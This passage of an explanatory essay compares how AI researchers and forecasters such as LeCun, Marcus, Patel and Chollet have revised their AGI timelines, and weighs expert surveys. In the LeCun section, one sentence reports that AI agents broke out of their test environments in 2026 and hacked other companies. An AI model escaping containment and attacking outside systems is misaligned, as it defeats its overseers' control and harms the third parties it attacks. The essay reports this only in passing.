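Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, shortened their estimates in 2023, two years before Chollet announced his new one. In May, Hinton told the *New York Times* he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further. He then posted a new guess of 5 to 20 years, though he had little confidence in it. In July, Bengio told a US Senate hearing that he had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but that it might now be a few years or decades away.

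The other sceptics were reacting to models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. Chollet thought GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models, but it scored close to zero on ARC, so he saw no reason to expect AGI sooner. Hinton was impressed by how much these models could do. He also pointed out that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it, which brains cannot do. Chollet made a similar point about sharing in August 2025, but he was describing what AGI would be like once someone built it.

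LeCun knew the same models but hardly reacted to them. In late 2023, when he led AI research at Meta, he ruled out AGI for at least five years, The Decoder reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. He thought AI would reach the intelligence of a cat or a dog first. He considered text a very poor source of information, and said a system could take in 20,000 years' worth of reading and still miss that when one thing is identical to another, the reverse must also be true.

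LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its own actions. A child pushing a cup towards the edge of a table can predict that it will fall, and can plan accordingly, for instance by moving the cup back before reaching for something behind it. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to train such models on video. Some video models predict every pixel of the next frame, but LeCun wants a system that predicts what the objects will do. Such a system could predict that the cup will fall without also predicting how the light will glint on it.

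Yann LeCun said at Davos in January 2026, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs," according to Fortune (2026). In the same debate, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put AGI five to ten years away. A month later, LeCun told a summit in New Delhi that expectations were overblown (Capacity, *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away*, 2026).

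LeCun's position resembles Chollet's 2024 position. He is sure which method will fail and has a favourite replacement, but neither implies a date for AGI. He also dislikes the term AGI for the same reason as Chollet. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that human intelligence is quite specialised and that he prefers to speak of "advanced machine intelligence".

Chollet and LeCun differ in what could change their minds. Chollet thought models lacked the ability to adapt to a new task, and he had a test for it, so a high score from o3 was evidence against his view. LeCun thinks they lack an understanding of the physical world, and neither coloured grids nor mathematical proofs has much to do with that. In October 2026, after a year of remarkable results in mathematics, he told reporters in Seoul that AI outside mathematics and software development was still mostly replaying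 knowledge that people had accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). His exception for those two fields is close to Chollet's explanation that AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer.

Like Chollet, LeCun runs a young company built around his alternative to language models, and a short timeline could help him attract money and staff. He has mentioned five to ten years, but only as how long it would take if everything went well. Founding a company therefore does not always lead people to give early dates, which slightly weakens the suspicion that Chollet gives them because of Ndea.

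LeCun's estimate of 5 to 10 years falls within Hinton's range of 5 to 20, although the two are famous opponents. They disagree much more about how dangerous AI is. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three prize-winners who is not deeply worried about AI. When AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026 and hacked other companies, LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents had done what people asked of them.

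### Marcus and his bets

Marcus has changed his estimate less than anyone else in the table. In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as any flexible, general intelligence that is at least about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. To make the bet practical, he predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to do these five things:

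- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without gluing together existing libraries
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

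Musk, who never replied, would win the bet if AI managed at least three of the tasks. Marcus added in 2024 that a single system had to do all three.

AI has made the most visible progress on the last of these. GPT-6 Astra has formalised a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the hardest problems in mathematics, although one success does not show that it could formalise any proof it was given. The kitchen test looks furthest from being passed. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use comes anywhere near 1% of a person's productivity, and that the figure is hardly rising. Chollet's definition doesn't require a robot, so a machine could be AGI by his standard and still fail this test.

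Marcus's other well-known bet is weaker evidence of his views than it seems. In late 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least about 91% sure of winning, but Marcus could have accepted it even if he expected to lose, because he needed only a better than 9% chance. In September 2026, Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero", though a panel of judges will make the official count.

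Marcus's longer-range estimates are vague but consistent. According to the episode notes of the podcast Keen On America, he does not expect AGI in 2027 or perhaps even by 2050, but does expect it by 2100. In the World Science Festival conversation *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, from about spring 2026, he said it would probably come this century but possibly the next. He was more definite in his forecasts for 2026, where he ruled out AGI in both 2026 and 2027.

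Marcus and Chollet saw the same change in the field but drew different conclusions about dates. For decades Marcus has argued that AI needs to be neurosymbolic, the word Chollet used for Greenblatt's system. His evidence goes back to experiments he published in 1998, in which he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers unchanged, using only numbers that ended in the same digit. The networks handled new numbers with that ending but failed on numbers that ended in the other digit. Chollet drew much the same lesson from his 2016 logic experiments.

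By 2026 Marcus thought that companies had quietly adopted his view. He told the World Science Festival that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was the most impressive AI he had seen, and he called it neurosymbolic because it surrounds a language model with ordinary software. Chollet had said much the same about o3 and program search. Marcus did not shorten his estimate, though Chollet had cut his by five years, partly because he thought researchers had turned to the right ideas.

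Their definitions probably explain most of the difference. Chollet is waiting for one ability, efficient learning, and expects the rest to follow from it. Marcus thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so AGI will require a set of tools and then years of engineering to make them work together reliably. In 2022 he doubted that seven years would be enough to invent the tools and get them out of the laboratory. Because he expects that much work, one successful idea would bring his date only a little closer.

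Marcus came closest to wavering in October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of new mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system behind them "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could be a clever use of computer-checked proofs that would not work in any other field. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about the system for anyone to tell which.

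### Two people who tried to put the models to work

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is not in the table because he has given one clear estimate and does not appear to have revised it. In October 2025 he told Patel that it would take about a decade to build AI agents that an employer could use like an employee or an intern. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him as saying that agents at the time could not operate a computer well, did not remember what people told them, and were not intelligent enough.

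Part of Karpathy's evidence came from writing nanochat, a small and unusual piece of software. He had found the coding agents of the time unhelpful. They were good at code that is common on the internet, but they kept misreading his code by treating it as if it were written in the usual way. Chollet had described the same weakness to Carroll in 2024.

This kind of experience goes out of date quickly. Willison pointed out at the time that coding agents were already very useful for people who didn't expect them to replace a colleague, and the agents have improved a great deal since. But better coding doesn't solve the memory problem, because an agent that retains nothing from one day to the next still can't do an employee's job. Applying Karpathy's ten-year estimate to the models of late 2026 means guessing how much of that time he allotted to each problem.

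Patel's first revision also came from using the models. Patel (2025) wrote in June that trying to get useful work out of them had lengthened his timelines, though he did not say what they had been. He rated the models five out of ten at simple language tasks for his podcast and complained mainly that they did not improve with practice.

He gave two dates that he would bet on at even odds. The first was 2028, for AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing receipts. He expected progress to be slow for three reasons. An agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which would make each round of training expensive. Developers also had far fewer recordings of people using computers than they had text. Finally, even simple ideas take a long time to get working. About 18 months passed between GPT-4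 and o1, for example.

His second date was 2032, for AI that learns any office job by doing it, as easily and quickly as a person. He stressed that both dates were very uncertain and that superintelligence in 2028 was plausible. He thought AGI would come either this decade or much later. Developers had been more than quadrupling the computing power used in training each year. Another five years at that rate would increase it about a thousandfold, and he didn't think the world's chips, electricity or money could support such growth beyond 2030. After that, progress would depend mainly on new ideas, and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would fall.

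### Why Chollet and Patel moved in opposite directions in 2025

Between the summers of 2024 and 2025, Chollet halved his estimate while Patel lengthened his, although they were watching the same models and agreed about what was new. Patel wrote that o3 was "actually reasoning" and described the intelligence behind the best coding tools as a baby version of general intelligence, a more favourable description than Chollet's "non-zero fluid intelligence".

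o3 could take years off Chollet's estimate without changing Patel's because they disagreed about what was holding AI back. Chollet thought the obstacle was that models could not adapt to a new task, a problem o3 partly solved. Patel was concerned that models do not retain what they learn, which o3 did not fix.

Chollet had also been testing the models on short, separate puzzles, while Patel wanted help with continuing work that he judged by his own taste. Rapid progress will be visible on puzzles well before it is visible in work like Patel's.

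Chollet and Patel ended up with similar estimates, which matters more than the direction in which each moved. In August 2025 Chollet expected AGI in about 2030. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any office job as quickly as a person, which is close to Chollet's definition of AGI but covers fewer kinds of task. The gap of about two years is small given how uncertain both were.

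Others doubted that the obstacle Patel described was as serious as he thought. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, replied that reasoning models had already become much better at learning from information in the prompt, and cited their progress on ARC-AGI as evidence. On this view, a model may be able to learn a job without changing its parameters if it has well-organised access to the relevant records, such as every article a writer has published and how many people read each one. The newsletter expected this to start feeling like rapid adaptation in about 2027.

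Ryan Greenblatt, whose date for drastic change was also about 2032, made a different objection in a comment on Patel's essay. He thought people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting a little. Reinforcement learning lets a model do the same. Models were worse at it, he wrote, because they judged their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but both weaknesses were a matter of degree and were shrinking. If Greenblatt is right, models will gradually get better at learning on the job without anyone having to invent a new method.

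### Patel's reversal in November 2026

At the end of 2025, Patel was still cautious about the next few years. Developers were paying companies to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) took this as a sign that models were not about to learn as people do, because if they were, nobody would need to train them in each skill separately. Chollet made a similar argument in March 2026, when he attributed the models' gains to heavy training on problems with checkable answers and did not change his estimated date for AGI.

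Patel has since come to see training on checkable problems as a reason to expect superintelligence soon. In Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Three months of arguing with people, and of watching AI progress in subjects such as mathematics, had changed his mind. His new argument has three steps:

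1. Within a couple of years, and possibly within months, AI will be as good at AI research as the best people.
2. Automated research will then fit many years of progress into one.
3. Soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027, AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

The second step means that present models don't need to learn on the job, only to be good enough at research to find out how later models could. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made the same point in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. He said superhuman programming would speed up research, so an advance that seemed due in 2032 might come much sooner. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn on the job by the end of 2028.

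Patel's chief evidence was a report of 5 November by METR, which measures how long a task AI can handle. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If Patel's date of 2032 had assumed the older pace, doubling that pace from November 2026 would give him reason to move the date to about late 2029, even without an intelligence explosion. The finding is limited to one company and to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

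Patel's opinion of present models stayed the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answered a reader who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that the models' inability to learn limits their usefulness, and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all office work. His daily experience had pushed his estimate up in 2025, but by late 2026 he no longer thought that experience was a good guide to when AGI would arrive.

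Chollet and Patel now both name 2030, but for conflicting reasons. Patel relies on AI research speeding itself up, a process Chollet has argued since 2017 will run into bottlenecks. Those bottlenecks would greatly weaken Patel's main reason for expecting superintelligence by 2030. But if Patel is right, Chollet's date for AGI is probably too late, because automated researchers would also be looking for the ideas Chollet thinks are missing.

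Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, accepts part of Patel's argument. In April 2025 he had told Patel that AI able to replace any remote worker would come in about 2045. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil also sees a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He expects AI to beat any video game sold on Steam, the online games shop, and robots to fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027.

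Many other people revised their estimates that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to the METR report and noted that many sceptics remained. These revisions were the latest of several swings in opinion. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, timelines shortened after o1 and o3 appeared, a more sceptical period followed in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

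Chollet mostly did not follow this pattern. He announced a shorter estimate in August 2025, during the sceptical period, and kept it in March 2026, when many others were shortening theirs. Kokotajlo's estimates changed much more. His median was 2027 when he wrote *AI 2027*, 2028 in June 2025 and 2034 in January 2026, and by November he expected superintelligence in 2027. Those dates don't all refer to the same milestone, but they show how much a forecast can move when the forecaster follows measured trends closely. Chollet watches for the discovery of missing ideas, which happens rarely, so he has fewer reasons to revise his estimate.

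### What the group surveys asked

Two surveys of larger groups make Chollet's date seem rash. In a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for a demanding level of AI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests.

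The first survey doesn't contradict Chollet, because its question was about a method, not a date, and he agrees with the 76% majority. LeCun and Marcus also agree with the majority, but neither shares Chollet's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

The second survey's panel did have to give dates, but for when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI in Chollet's sense could arrive before it had mastered any profession. Including every occupation makes the panel's date much later, because AI has to reach the standard in even the slowest one. AI might beat most accountants, translators and programmers by 2032 and still not meet the standard until it beats the best psychotherapists and diplomats 15 years later.

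The panel's medians also apply only if AI reaches this level within the century. If a forecaster sees an 80% chance of that and gives 2050 as the median if it happens, they see only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050, and their true median is later. The panel is therefore more sceptical than the headline figures suggest. But a median doesn't show how widely the answers were spread, and some members may well have given dates close to Chollet's.

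The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3, before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR's report on Anthropic. In early 2026 Patel also thought that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He has since changed his mind, and the panel's members may have too, but the survey was too early to show whether they did.

These differences don't explain the whole gap. If AGI in Chollet's sense arrived in 2030, it would have 17 to 20 years to overtake the best professionals by the panel's date. A person can easily need that long to reach the top tenth of a difficult profession, but Chollet imagines many copies of an AI learning different trades at once and sharing what they learn, which should take far less time. Anyone who accepts both his date and that picture would expect AI to reach the panel's standard in the 2030s, so the typical panel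 member probably does think Chollet's date is too early.
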